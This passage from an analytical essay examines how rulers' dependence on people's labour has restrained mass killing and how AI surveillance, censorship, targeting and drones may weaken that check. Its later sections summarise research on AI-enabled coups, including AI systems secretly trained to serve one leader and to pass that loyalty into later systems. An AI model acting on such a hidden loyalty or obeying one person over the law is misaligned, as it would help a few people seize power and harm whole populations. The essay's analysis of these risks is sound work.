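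Hoeffler describes a local study of Rwanda that supports this. Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau surveyed a community in the north-west before the genocide and traced its members afterwards. They had identified only one person as Tutsi in the first survey, yet about 5% of the population died in the violence. Many victims owned more land than their neighbours or had a reputation as troublemakers. Their productivity doesn't seem to have protected them, and their property may have made them targets.

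The Task Force's list also includes killings by rebels. Hoeffler thinks oil income can't easily explain these, because oil companies usually deal with governments and avoid rebel-held territory.

The association with resources may not be reliable either. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant relationship between natural resource income and genocide between 1960 and 1999, although they also used the Task Force's data. Marie Besançon, who covered 1960 to 2001, found some evidence that resource income raised the risk. The extra years and differences in how researchers measure resources may each explain part of the disagreement. A measure that combines oil with coffee or cotton would tend to hide the effect, because growing those crops takes a lot of labour.

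### Money from outside

In a civil war, both sides need civilians for recruits, food, shelter, transport and information. Hoeffler concludes from a survey of the research that armed groups kill more civilians when they have another source of support, such as a foreign sponsor or natural resources.

Querido's 2009 study is the most relevant because it covers only killing by governments. It found that African governments were more likely to use violence against civilians where the country had oil or alluvial diamonds (diamonds in riverbeds, which people can dig out by hand). The number of deaths was also higher in countries that produced both. Hoeffler suggests that a government with this income can attack the civilians who support its enemies, which would do it too much harm if it depended on those same people.

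Querido's results hold for offshore as well as onshore oil. Nobody lives on an offshore oilfield, so the offshore result is hard to explain as governments killing people to clear land. But offshore oil also provides income to whoever holds power, and a ruler might kill to keep that income even if he still needed people's work.

Foreign aid is another income that a government doesn't have to earn from its own people. Jean-Paul Azam and Hoeffler compared African countries and found that those receiving more aid had more refugees, their stand-in for violence against civilians. They took this as evidence that aid lets armies terrorise people whose support they would otherwise need. Hoeffler has since pointed out two weaknesses in the study. Donors may send more money to countries because people there are already suffering, and later data suggest that opposition groups in Africa kill more civilians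 than government forces do.

Evidence on rebels is more detailed but mixed. Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood found that rebels with foreign funding committed more atrocities. The violence was worse when they had several sponsors, since no single one could restrain them, and less severe when the sponsor was a democracy. In another study, Wood found that foreign support made militarily strong rebels more violent, but that income from gemstones or drugs had no effect. If rebels became more violent only because they no longer needed civilians' support, income from gemstones or drugs should have made them more violent too.

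People's work can also give a ruler a reason to kill them if it helps the government's enemies, for example by feeding a rebel army. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay found that governments were more likely to commit mass killing (defined as more than 50,000 deaths) where civilians gave guerrillas a lot of active support. Some of those civilians may have turned to the guerrillas because the government had already attacked them.

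Studies of civil war find that violence often falls when world prices rise for crops that need many workers, but is more likely to increase when the price of oil rises. Reverse causation is less of a problem here because most governments can't control world prices. But the usual explanation is that people with well-paid farm work are less willing to join an army, which would limit recruitment whether or not the ruler valued anyone's labour.

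Taxes may also matter because they encourage public scrutiny of government. Hoeffler notes that governments with large resource incomes depend less on taxes, so the population scrutinises their budgets less. Oil could then lead to killing by weakening legislatures and courts, even if the ruler never considered the economic value of the victims. Better control of government spending might reduce the risk if weak institutions are the problem, but it would do little if the ruler has no use for the people.

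A ruler's need for taxes also protects only those who pay them. Suppose the minority in the invented country had no claim on national income and paid 10% of what it produced in tax. Killing all 40 people would cost the government 4 units a year, because it never received the other 36 they produced. Subsistence farmers can work hard all their lives and still provide a distant government with almost no revenue.

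### Killing workers the state needed

The Holocaust is the clearest case of a government killing people whose work it badly needed. In November 1941, Hinrich Lohse, who ran the German administration in the Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked Berlin whether he should have all the Jews there killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers. Berlin replied that economic considerations should play no part. Curt von Gienanth, the German military commander in occupied Poland, lost his post within weeks of warning in September 1942 that Jews made up about 300,000 of the million or so industrial workers there, and that removing them at once would damage the war effort.

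Some people lived longer because their labour was useful. The Łódź ghetto made uniforms and other goods for the Germans and lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland. But in September 1942 the Germans took away about 15,000 people they considered unfit for work, mostly children, the old and the sick, and murdered them. When they closed the ghetto, they sent most of the remaining 70,000 or so people to Auschwitz. Elsewhere in Poland, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers over two days in November 1943, after revolts at the Treblinka and Sobibor death camps had made Himmler fear more resistance.

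Cambodia fits the model even less well. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979, had almost no resource rents and wanted to build their economy on rice grown largely by hand. In the model, a ruler without rents gains from killing people only if they receive more than they produce, and Cambodians on starvation rations clearly did not. Yet more than a million people died from execution, hunger, disease and overwork. Cadres told people from the cities that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. In effect, the cadres were making the model's calculation, but with a lower value for labour than the regime's own economic plans implied.

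Esteban and colleagues cite Cambodia and Stalin's Soviet Union as mass killings that took place without an armed opposition, which supports their claim that mass killing can be a policy separate from any military goal. But the victims of Stalin's campaign against "kulaks", the supposedly rich peasants, included many of the most productive farmers in a country that needed grain. A few exceptions can't refute the model, because it is about probabilities, but these are among the deadliest mass killings of the twentieth century. In each, the leaders' ideology or fear of enemies seems to have outweighed their need for labour.

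### Forced labour

A ruler who needs people's work doesn't have to treat them well to get it. Suppose a prisoner in a labour camp produces work worth 1 a year on full rations and costs 0.6 to keep, which leaves a profit of 0.4. On starvation rations the prisoner dies after a year, but produces 0.7 and costs 0.2, which leaves 0.5. Starvation is more profitable unless finding a replacement costs more than 0.1. The camp depends on labour in both cases, but it has a reason to keep a particular prisoner alive only if new prisoners are hard to get.

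King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as a private possession from 1885 to 1908 and depended on its people's labour. Collecting wild rubber took huge numbers of workers, so company agents held women hostage until the men of their village brought in enough rubber, and soldiers killed villagers who resisted or fell short. Many historians think the population fell by millions, mostly through disease, hunger and flight, although nobody had counted it beforehand. Rubber was at least as labour-intensive as timber, so the lack of an association between timber and mass killing in the modern data doesn't mean that such industries are safe for workers.

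Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners of war changed as its need for workers grew. In 1941 German leaders expected a quick victory and saw little use for the prisoners. About two million had died by early 1942, mainly from hunger, cold and disease. As the war continued and labour ran short, Germany put many of the survivors to work in mines, farms and factories. The death rate fell, but more than a million others died before the end of the war.

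When the Herero people of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rebelled in 1904, the governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed exterminating them, partly because the colony needed them as labourers and cattle herders. General Lothar von Trotha took over the war and in October ordered his troops to shoot every Herero man they found in German territory and to drive out the women and children. Tens of thousands of Herero died, many of thirst in the desert. Berlin cancelled the order in December, and the army put the survivors in camps and made them build railways and work for settlers. By official German figures, 7,682 of about 17,000 Herero and Nama prisoners, or 45%, had died by March 1907.

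## How far has AI already replaced people in surveillance, censorship and armed force?

Governments need people to watch suspects, read their messages, arrest them and, in a massacre, shoot them. AI could do some of this work instead of people, or it could help the same people do more of it. A police department that buys facial recognition might dismiss half its officers, or it might keep them all and catch twice as many suspects. Dismissing officers leaves fewer who could refuse an order, while keeping them all leaves that number unchanged but means each officer who obeys can do more harm.

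### Watching people

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, is the usual benchmark for surveillance that relies on people. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the archive that keeps its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million.

The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that China has about 100,000 domestic political police (*The Sentinel State*, The Diplomat, 2024) and that 0.7% to 1.1% of its population are informants (China Leadership Monitor).

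| | East Germany, late 1980s | China, recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Political police | 91,015 (one per 176 people) | About 100,000 (one per 14,000) |
| Informers | 189,000 (one per 85) | 9.8–15.4 million (one per 91–143) |

China has about one-eightieth as many political police per person as East Germany had, but nearly as many informers. The comparison is rough because the Stasi also ran foreign spies and investigated crimes, while China's roughly 2 million uniformed police share the work of surveillance. Pei's count of informers also leaves out the specialised informants the police recruit.

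China needs few political police, but Pei argues that its surveillance still relies mainly on labour and organisation rather than technology. Cameras have many blind spots, and someone still has to check where the people on police watchlists are. Neighbourhood committees, universities and state-owned companies do some of this watching, so the small number of political police is weak evidence of how many people AI has replaced.

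*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. It combines reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as boycott threats.

Chinese police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. This makes the technology's effect on unrest hard to measure, because a simple comparison would show the most AI in the places with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using local weather, such as thunder, which helps predict whether a place will have unrest when people are protesting elsewhere in China.

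Weather that favoured unrest had less effect on it where the police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition weakened the effect by about a quarter. For a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the article reports that the effect fell by half, although the numbers in its table imply about 60%. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, so the result is less likely to simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

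But in average weather, the same regression shows almost no difference in unrest between places with more police AI and places with less, so facial recognition didn't necessarily prevent a quarter of all unrest. AI may still have reduced unrest, and the comparison would miss this if police bought AI where they expected trouble. The weather result is also not certain, since it was significant at the 5% level in only two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report.

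Their findings on staffing are the clearest sign that AI has replaced anyone. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. But a fall in hiring doesn't necessarily mean a smaller police force, and departments may have hired less because they had spent the money on software. The desk officers still have to interpret what the software finds.

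### What rulers do with better information

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance changes how many people a dictator has to keep happy. Suppose 1,000 people are discontented and 20 of them would organise protests. Giving welfare to all 1,000 costs 1,000 units and keeps the other 980 from joining the protests. Imprisoning one person costs 10 units. If the police can't tell who the organisers are, they have to imprison nearly everyone, which costs almost 10,000. If surveillance improves until one in four of the people they arrest is an organiser, they can catch all 20 with 80 arrests. Imprisoning those 80 people costs 800, which is less than welfare.

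Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that different parts of China completed at different times. The first phase consisted mainly of databases for tracking people. Counties that finished it early went on to spend between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the others. Their welfare spending grew more slowly, and the shortfall roughly matched the extra security spending.

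In a later phase, 660 counties and districts tested networks of street cameras. The number of political prisoners almost doubled there relative to other counties, though from an average of only 0.13 a year per county. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide.

The increase in security spending doesn't suggest that these systems saved labour. Most of them also weren't AI in the current sense, because the last pilot counties finished installing their cameras in 2012, before facial recognition was accurate enough for wide use. The study is better evidence of what a ruler does with more information than of what AI adds.

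Better information can make repression less violent. Xu cites research by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon on communist Bulgaria, where the security service replaced mass repression with surveillance and more selective arrests as it learned more about individual citizens. This fits Greitens's argument that poor intelligence makes police more violent. But both arguments depend on the ruler wanting to stop opposition. A ruler who wants to destroy a whole group could use the same information to find its members.

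Machines may also provoke less resentment than informers do. Xu (2022), in work presented at Rutgers University, found that digital and human surveillance both discouraged political participation, but that digital surveillance seemed able to expand without much public resistance. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that they then get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

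So far, AI seems to have made China's police more effective and reduced their hiring of patrol officers, without removing the need for a large network of informers.

### Censorship

In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that when a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat joked about the conversation to a colleague, the message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

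Human censors could not check private messages on this scale. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023. If each sent ten messages a day, and a reviewer could judge one every five seconds, checking them all would take about 1.8 million reviewers working eight-hour shifts, nearly as many people as China has in its uniformed police.

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says that AI now screens posts first on the big Chinese platforms, blocking some and flagging others, and that people decide the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents about the censorship and surveillance technology that China exports show a similar division of labour, in which analysts review the system's alerts and adjust its sensitivity.

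Developers have also begun to use language models for censorship. In 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of about 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag posts on subjects such as corruption, rural poverty and Taiwan. A language model can judge a whole sentence, so it may catch a veiled complaint that contains no banned word. The leak didn't show how many human censors such a system could replace.

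AI has increased the amount that censors can check, but it is much less clear that it has reduced the number of censors. Law says it is also unclear whether AI has reduced costs. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion, and nobody has shown that AI has reduced that spending.

### Internet access and killing in Syria

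A government can also control information by turning off the internet, which takes very few people and no AI. When Syria's uprising began in 2011, most of the country's internet access depended on one state-owned company.

The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied how the Syrian government's control of the internet was related to its killing, and argues in *Repression Technology* (2020) that governments face a trade-off. Leaving the internet on lets them spy on their opponents and choose particular people to kill. Turning it off makes it harder for opponents to organise, but the government then knows less about them, so more of its violence is indiscriminate.

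In *Information Control & State Repression*, a conference paper with early results, Gohdes (2014) compared Syrian provinces between June 2013 and April 2014. She used machine learning to help sort about 60,000 records of killings. A killing counted as targeted if, for example, the record mentioned arrest, torture or execution, and as untargeted if it mentioned shelling or bombing. About one in four killings was targeted where the internet was fully available, but fewer than one in ten where there was no access.

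These proportions don't show whether the internet saved lives. Suppose a province with full access has 25 targeted killings and 75 untargeted ones, or 100 deaths. If the targeted share is 10% in a province without access, there may have been 25 targeted killings and 225 untargeted ones, or 250 deaths. But there may instead have been about 8 targeted killings and 75 untargeted ones, or about 83 deaths. The army may also have cut the internet where it was already planning to bomb, or the bombing may have destroyed the cables.

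Nationwide internet shutdowns seem to have accompanied military offensives. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone*, Gohdes found that violence was 26.3% higher on the day before a shutdown and 8.6% higher during it. The increase began while the internet was still on, so the shutdowns can't have caused all of it.

The Syrian government also does not seem to have used internet shutdowns to hide massacres. Gohdes found no systematic change in the share of killings that went unrecorded on days without internet. In a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book, however, she says that Iran's shutdown during protests in November 2019 came with mass repression and was meant to cover it up, much as the blackout of January 2026 may have been.

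The same brief contains some of the best evidence that electronic surveillance can replace people. Gohdes writes that such surveillance lets a state reach parts of society where it would otherwise need years to build up trustworthy local agents. Electronic surveillance mattered less in parts of Syria where the government already had forces and could gather intelligence in the usual way. A ruler could therefore use it to find opponents in places where nobody would inform on them.

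Gohdes measured internet access rather than AI, and the Chinese studies measured unrest, spending and arrests but not killing. None of this work tests whether AI makes mass killing more or less likely.

### Frightened citizens and flattering officials

AI systems learn to detect dissent from examples. Under repression, people who fear arrest stop saying what they think or say it in code, so the systems have little open dissent to learn from. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Roberts, examines this weakness and how data from democracies can make up for it.

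Eddie Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The system censored less accurately the more censorship and repression there had been before, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Accuracy fell furthest during crises, when people said what they really thought and expressed opinions that were new to the system. In a later conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this a fundamental limitation on what AI can do for autocrats.

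In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang doubts that better algorithms, more computing power or more data could solve the problem. Data from freer countries can help, because people there criticise the Chinese government openly. But Law points out that Chinese users have their own slang and puns, which foreign posts don't contain and foreign workers can't easily decode. In 2022, protesters against China's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for.

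Language models may have made this limitation less serious. Developers train them on text from around the world, so a censorship system built on one can draw on a good deal of uncensored political argument. It would still struggle with newly invented jokes.

Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that officials will manipulate any figures that affect their careers, and that machine learning can't fix this because the problem is political. An AI system trained on the exaggerated harvest reports from China's famine years would have predicted plenty of grain.

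Both problems make it harder for a ruler to know what people think or how well the country is doing. They matter much less for identifying people, because a citizen can't hide a face, an address or an ethnic group that the state has already recorded as easily as an opinion. This may be why facial recognition seems to help Chinese police even though censorship systems suffer from bad data.

That difference matters for mass killing because a government that targets people for their beliefs has to find out what those beliefs are, while one that targets an ethnic minority may need only a population register, like the one Dutch civil servants made for the Germans. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note that Nazi Germany used IBM's technology to help organise genocide, and find that some current AI systems record group traits that can identify vulnerable minorities.

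Bad data could make killing less selective. A ruler who knows his surveillance system can't tell loyal citizens from disloyal ones may decide to treat everyone in a suspect region or group as an enemy.

### Targeting and drones

Sania and colleagues compare six AI systems in democracies and autocracies. One is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, western China, which combines data on residents and flags some of them for police to investigate. Another is Sfera, a facial recognition system in Moscow. A third is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in the war in Gaza. These systems help select people, but police or soldiers still make the arrests and carry out the attacks.

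Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may be a weak safeguard. Sania and colleagues conclude that human oversight fails when the people using a system don't follow the rules for checking it. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the AI system Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, Lavender replaced people in much of the work of choosing targets but left them formally responsible for it.

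Drones have no pilot on board, but they still need many people on the ground. The US Air Force said in 2011 that it needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, more than it needed for an F-16 fighter mission. These people included mechanics and analysts who watched the drone's video. AI can now do some of the analysts' work, but it doesn't repair engines or load missiles.

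The small drones used in Ukraine need far fewer people. By 2025, some could lock on to a target that a pilot had chosen and steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cut the radio link. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, estimated that this technology raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew would hit about five times as many targets with the same number of drones. People still have to choose the targets, launch the drones, charge the batteries and bring explosives to the front.

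Weapons that can attack without an operator's guidance have existed for several years. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used drones and other weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any of these weapons had killed someone without an operator's guidance.

Governments have also used human-operated drones inside their own countries. In January 2022, during Ethiopia's war with forces from its Tigray region, a government drone strike killed at least 57 people at a camp for displaced civilians. Haiti's government began using explosive drones against gangs in its capital in March 2025, with help from foreign contractors, and some of the strikes have killed children. Neither government needed AI to replace the drone crews. Drones let both governments attack places their soldiers could not easily enter,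 and contractors let Haiti's government find operators outside its own police.

AI has mainly made drone crews more effective, although it may already have reduced the number of people needed to analyse video and choose targets. In most of the mass killings described earlier, people also had to search houses, guard prisoners and take them to the places where they were killed. Armed drones can kill people who run away, but they do little of this other work.

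## Which checks would weaken if AI did the work?

Rulers have always needed other people to do their work. In an interview with Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast pointed out that even Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes or hold all the guns himself. La Boétie said much the same about tyrants in the 16th century. Davidson thinks this may stop being true, because AI systems could do the work instead.

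### The argument

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group in Oxford. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, seizes power by using AI systems in place of human supporters.

"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. For example, a president might insist that military robots put his orders above the law. The second is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, then have them build the same loyalty into later systems, including those the army buys. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

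All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the study came out. AI has become much better at programming and hacking since then, but no army has robots that can fully replace its soldiers.

Openly loyal AI systems matter most for mass killing because they would replace people who might refuse to take part. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access to AI are mainly ways of taking power, but they could still lead to killing, since successful coups are among the strongest triggers of mass killing. Davidson et al. also warn of atrocities under a leader who could replace even his closest allies with AI.

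*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. It argues that states serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because every state has had it. A government can't do too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can refuse particular orders. Competition with other countries could push governments to automate this work even if nobody wanted to escape these limits.

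In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) define the curse as what happens when governments and companies can get their income from AI instead of people, and so lose their incentive to invest in people. Their argument is mostly about wages, schools and welfare, and a ruler who has no reason to build schools doesn't necessarily have a reason to kill anyone.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its model, Claude, makes a similar argument. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might.

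The arguments in these works are about systems that mostly don't exist yet. They also assume that dependence on people has restrained rulers, which is hard to show. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* repeats the common story that guns gave mass armies the advantage over armoured knights, and rulers then had to share power with the masses. One commenter objects that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the knights' dominance by about 1500 without bringing democracy. The cases in the earlier sections are better evidence, because they show what particular people did when a government wanted others dead.

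### What each check depends on

AI could weaken a check directly, by doing work that people could otherwise refuse to do. It could also weaken one indirectly, as when a court keeps all its legal powers but loses the police officers who would have enforced its rulings against the ruler.

| Check | Human act that gives it force | What AI would have to do instead | Does it do so now? | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
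| Elections | People vote, and officials and soldiers accept the result | Keep a defeated ruler in office without them | No | Indirect |
| Courts and legislatures | Officials and police carry out rulings and laws | Run and police the country on the ruler's orders | Only some of the paperwork | Indirect |
| Free press | Insiders talk, reporters publish, the public reacts | Do the secret work and censor the news | Much of the censorship | Indirect |
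| Divided forces | A rival commander resists | Give one person enough force to win or to deter rivals | No | Mostly indirect |
| Refusal by killers | Soldiers and police decline to shoot | Find, hold and kill people | Some choice of targets and guidance of weapons | Direct |
| Refusal by officials | Officials delay, leak or decline to organise | Keep registers, pick out victims, plan transport | Parts of it | Direct |
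| Defection | Many soldiers and officials stop serving at once | Protect the ruler without them | No | Direct |
| Economic dependence | People work and pay taxes | Produce most of a country's income | No | Direct |

### Killers and officials

Using AI to replace the people who shoot might change less than one would expect, because their refusals usually saved few lives, as at Józefów. Refusals by officials sometimes saved thousands, as in Bulgaria.

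Officials' work is also easier to automate than soldiers' work. Software can match a population register against a list of names, but searching a house or guarding a column of prisoners is physical work. AI may therefore make officials' refusal less of an obstacle well before it can replace most soldiers.

Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could watch more people and prosecute more opponents under existing laws, without needing the legislature to approve new ones.

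### Defection

A ruler could stop a mass defection by replacing only some of his soldiers. In the earlier example, the regime's chance of survival equals the share of 100 officers who obey, and each officer obeys only if he thinks that chance is above 75%.

If machines that always obey replace some of the officers, the regime's chance of survival equals the machines' share of the force even when every remaining officer refuses. Once that share passes 75%, each remaining officer does better by obeying, whatever he expects the others to do. If harsh punishment for refusing lowers the threshold to 25%, replacing just over a quarter of the officers is enough.

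In some groups, a ruler would need to replace only one officer with a machine to make the whole group obey. In the earlier group of ten, one officer's refusal on grounds of conscience led the other nine to refuse. If a machine replaced that officer, all ten would obey. The ruler would have to know which officer to replace, but surveillance might help him find out.

Automation also creates a new risk for the ruler, because whoever controls the machines could take all of them to the other side at once, while soldiers defect one at a time or in units. A ruler who doesn't understand the technology would have to trust the people who do.

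On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society opposed it and it couldn't run the country without those people's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace them, which would remove a check that operates even after a coup has succeeded.

### Work and taxes

The model of mass killing by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner shows how AI income might turn a ruler's indifference to people into a motive for killing them. In the invented country described earlier, with an income of 120, a minority of 40 people produced 40 but could claim only 30, a quarter of the total, so the ruling group profited from them.

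If AI systems produce a further A units without any human work, the minority's share becomes a quarter of 120 + A, which is more than the 40 units it produces once A is above 40. AI would therefore have to add only a third to the existing economy before the ruling group could gain from killing the minority, leaving aside the costs of the killing.

This assumes that the minority's claim grows with the economy. Suppose instead that AI does all the work and each of the 40 gets only 0.5 units a year to live on. Supporting them costs the ruling group 20 units a year, which is a sixth of an economy of 120 but less than 0.2% of an economy of 12,000. AI could remove the profit from keeping people alive while also making it very cheap to do so. Their safety would then depend on whether the ruling group was willing to spend even that much on them.

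### Elections, courts and the press

AI could make elections a weaker check on rulers even if they are still held. Milošević's election defeat in 2000 took effect because police and soldiers would not fire on the crowds who came to enforce it. Machines that obeyed orders to fire might have kept him in office. Forethought also worries about AI replacing staff in bodies meant to check the ruler, such as electoral commissions.

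In a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a quieter possibility in which Americans keep voting and grow richer while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Voters could still remove a president, but that would matter less if the president no longer made the important decisions.

The effect on courts depends on whose orders AI systems follow. A police officer can quietly ignore a judge's order to produce a prisoner, and many have. A system that reliably put court orders first would strengthen judges, while one that put the president first would leave them with nobody to enforce a ruling against him. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a military system whose designers told it to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which came first.

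Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if AI drafts, interprets and applies the law, legislation could become so complicated that people could no longer understand it or use the courts without AI. That would make it hard for legislators to block bills, because they couldn't understand them on their own.

A free press would lose sources. When people carry out a programme of mass killing, many of them know about it, and any of them might talk. If 500 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. If AI did the work and only five people knew, the chance would be about 5%. Relatives and survivors would still notice that people were missing, as German families did during the T4 killings, but perhaps only after many had died.

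### Divided forces

Dividing the armed forces can't prevent a massacre if one obedient force is enough to carry it out, and a ruler who personally controlled an automated force would always have one. Reluctant generals elsewhere would then matter only if they were willing to fight to stop it.

In an interview with AXRP, Davidson said that a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other nine-tenths did nothing in a crisis. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that coups succeed when soldiers believe everyone else already supports them. Plotters seize radio stations to create that belief.

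Separate forces could also share a weakness. If the army, the police and the presidential guard all bought systems from one company, a hidden loyalty or security flaw in those systems could affect all three, even if they remained formally separate under different commanders.

Davidson himself isn't sure that anyone could build a hidden loyalty into all of a military's AI systems. A real military would use hundreds of specialised systems to run different equipment, and contractors and security staff would be looking for sabotage.

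### The comparison with oil states

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that can do without most people's work. Many studies suggest resource wealth weakens public institutions in these states, according to Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment.

The outcomes vary widely, though. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

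Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of some oil states provided generous public services partly because they feared revolt. If they are right, Omanis benefited because they could threaten the ruler, even though he didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt the threat of revolt would protect people in an autocracy with advanced AI, since surveillance and drones could make a revolt hopeless.

Equatorial Guinea also shows the difference between neglecting people and killing them. Its worst mass killing took place in the 1970s under Francisco Macías Nguema, before the country produced any oil. Its oil-rich government has left most people in poverty but has not repeated that killing. Elsewhere, the evidence that oil leads to mass killing is mixed, and the estimated effect is small at ordinary levels of oil income.

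Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. They write that the curse is taking hold when countries that now tax a broad range of activity start to look like these. But Norway and Congo get almost the same share of revenue from resources and treat their people very differently. The share may show that a government could ignore its people and still fund itself, but not whether it will.

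Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and Drago and Laine think its strong institutions protected it. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that comparing Norway with Congo can't prove this, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. The objection is fair, but Drago and Laine also cite a study of many countries by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already highly democratic did not.

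The comparison with oil states understates the danger in two ways. Oil money can pay soldiers but can't replace them, so the rulers of even the richest oil state have to worry about their army. AI might eventually provide both the income and the force. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries that need people.

In another respect, the comparison with oil overstates the danger. A government usually controls the oil under its own territory, but much of the income from AI may go to companies in a few foreign countries. A state without its own AI industry would have to pay for these systems, probably with money its people had earned. The curse would then apply mainly to countries with AI companies, and some of these are long-established democracies.

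### Haven't small groups always been enough?

One objection to the whole argument is that rulers have never needed many willing killers. Valentino's work and the tiny staff at Treblinka both support this. If the human checks stopped few massacres, AI can't remove much restraint by weakening them.

This is largely right about small or despised minorities, but less convincing about the people best protected by the need for cooperation, such as the protesters in Belgrade and Jews with Bulgarian citizenship. AI could leave the most vulnerable groups about as exposed as they were and put many other people in similar danger.

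Treblinka also depended on clerks, police and railway workers elsewhere, and these are some of the people AI might replace.

### Machines still need people

Automated forces need mechanics, chips, fuel and spare parts. The mechanics could refuse too, and a foreign supplier could cut off parts or software.

A mechanic who services a drone in the morning may not know what it did in the afternoon. Milgram's experiments also suggest that people in supporting jobs may be less likely to refuse to take part than people with guns. Foreign suppliers are probably a stronger check on small countries, which can't make their own advanced chips, than on the United States or China.

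Forethought suggests that robots could eventually design and build other robots without human help. Until then, power would shift from soldiers to the smaller group of people who build and maintain machines. A ruler would still depend on these workers, but could more easily pay them well and watch them closely.

### Rivals and citizens would have AI too

Cheap drones can also help the weak. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* describes how Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on cargo trucks in June 2025 and struck bombers as far as Siberia. It predicts that rebels and small groups will gain similar abilities. Citizens could also use AI to document abuses or organise protests.

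But armed citizens are not necessarily safer. Mass killing has been much more common in violent uprisings than in nonviolent ones. It is uncertain whether taking up arms causes the killing, but a government that fears a drone attack from any apartment has a new reason to treat everyone in a district as an enemy. The New Atlantis itself predicts that strong states will respond by monitoring communications and by registering and tracking everyone in their territory.

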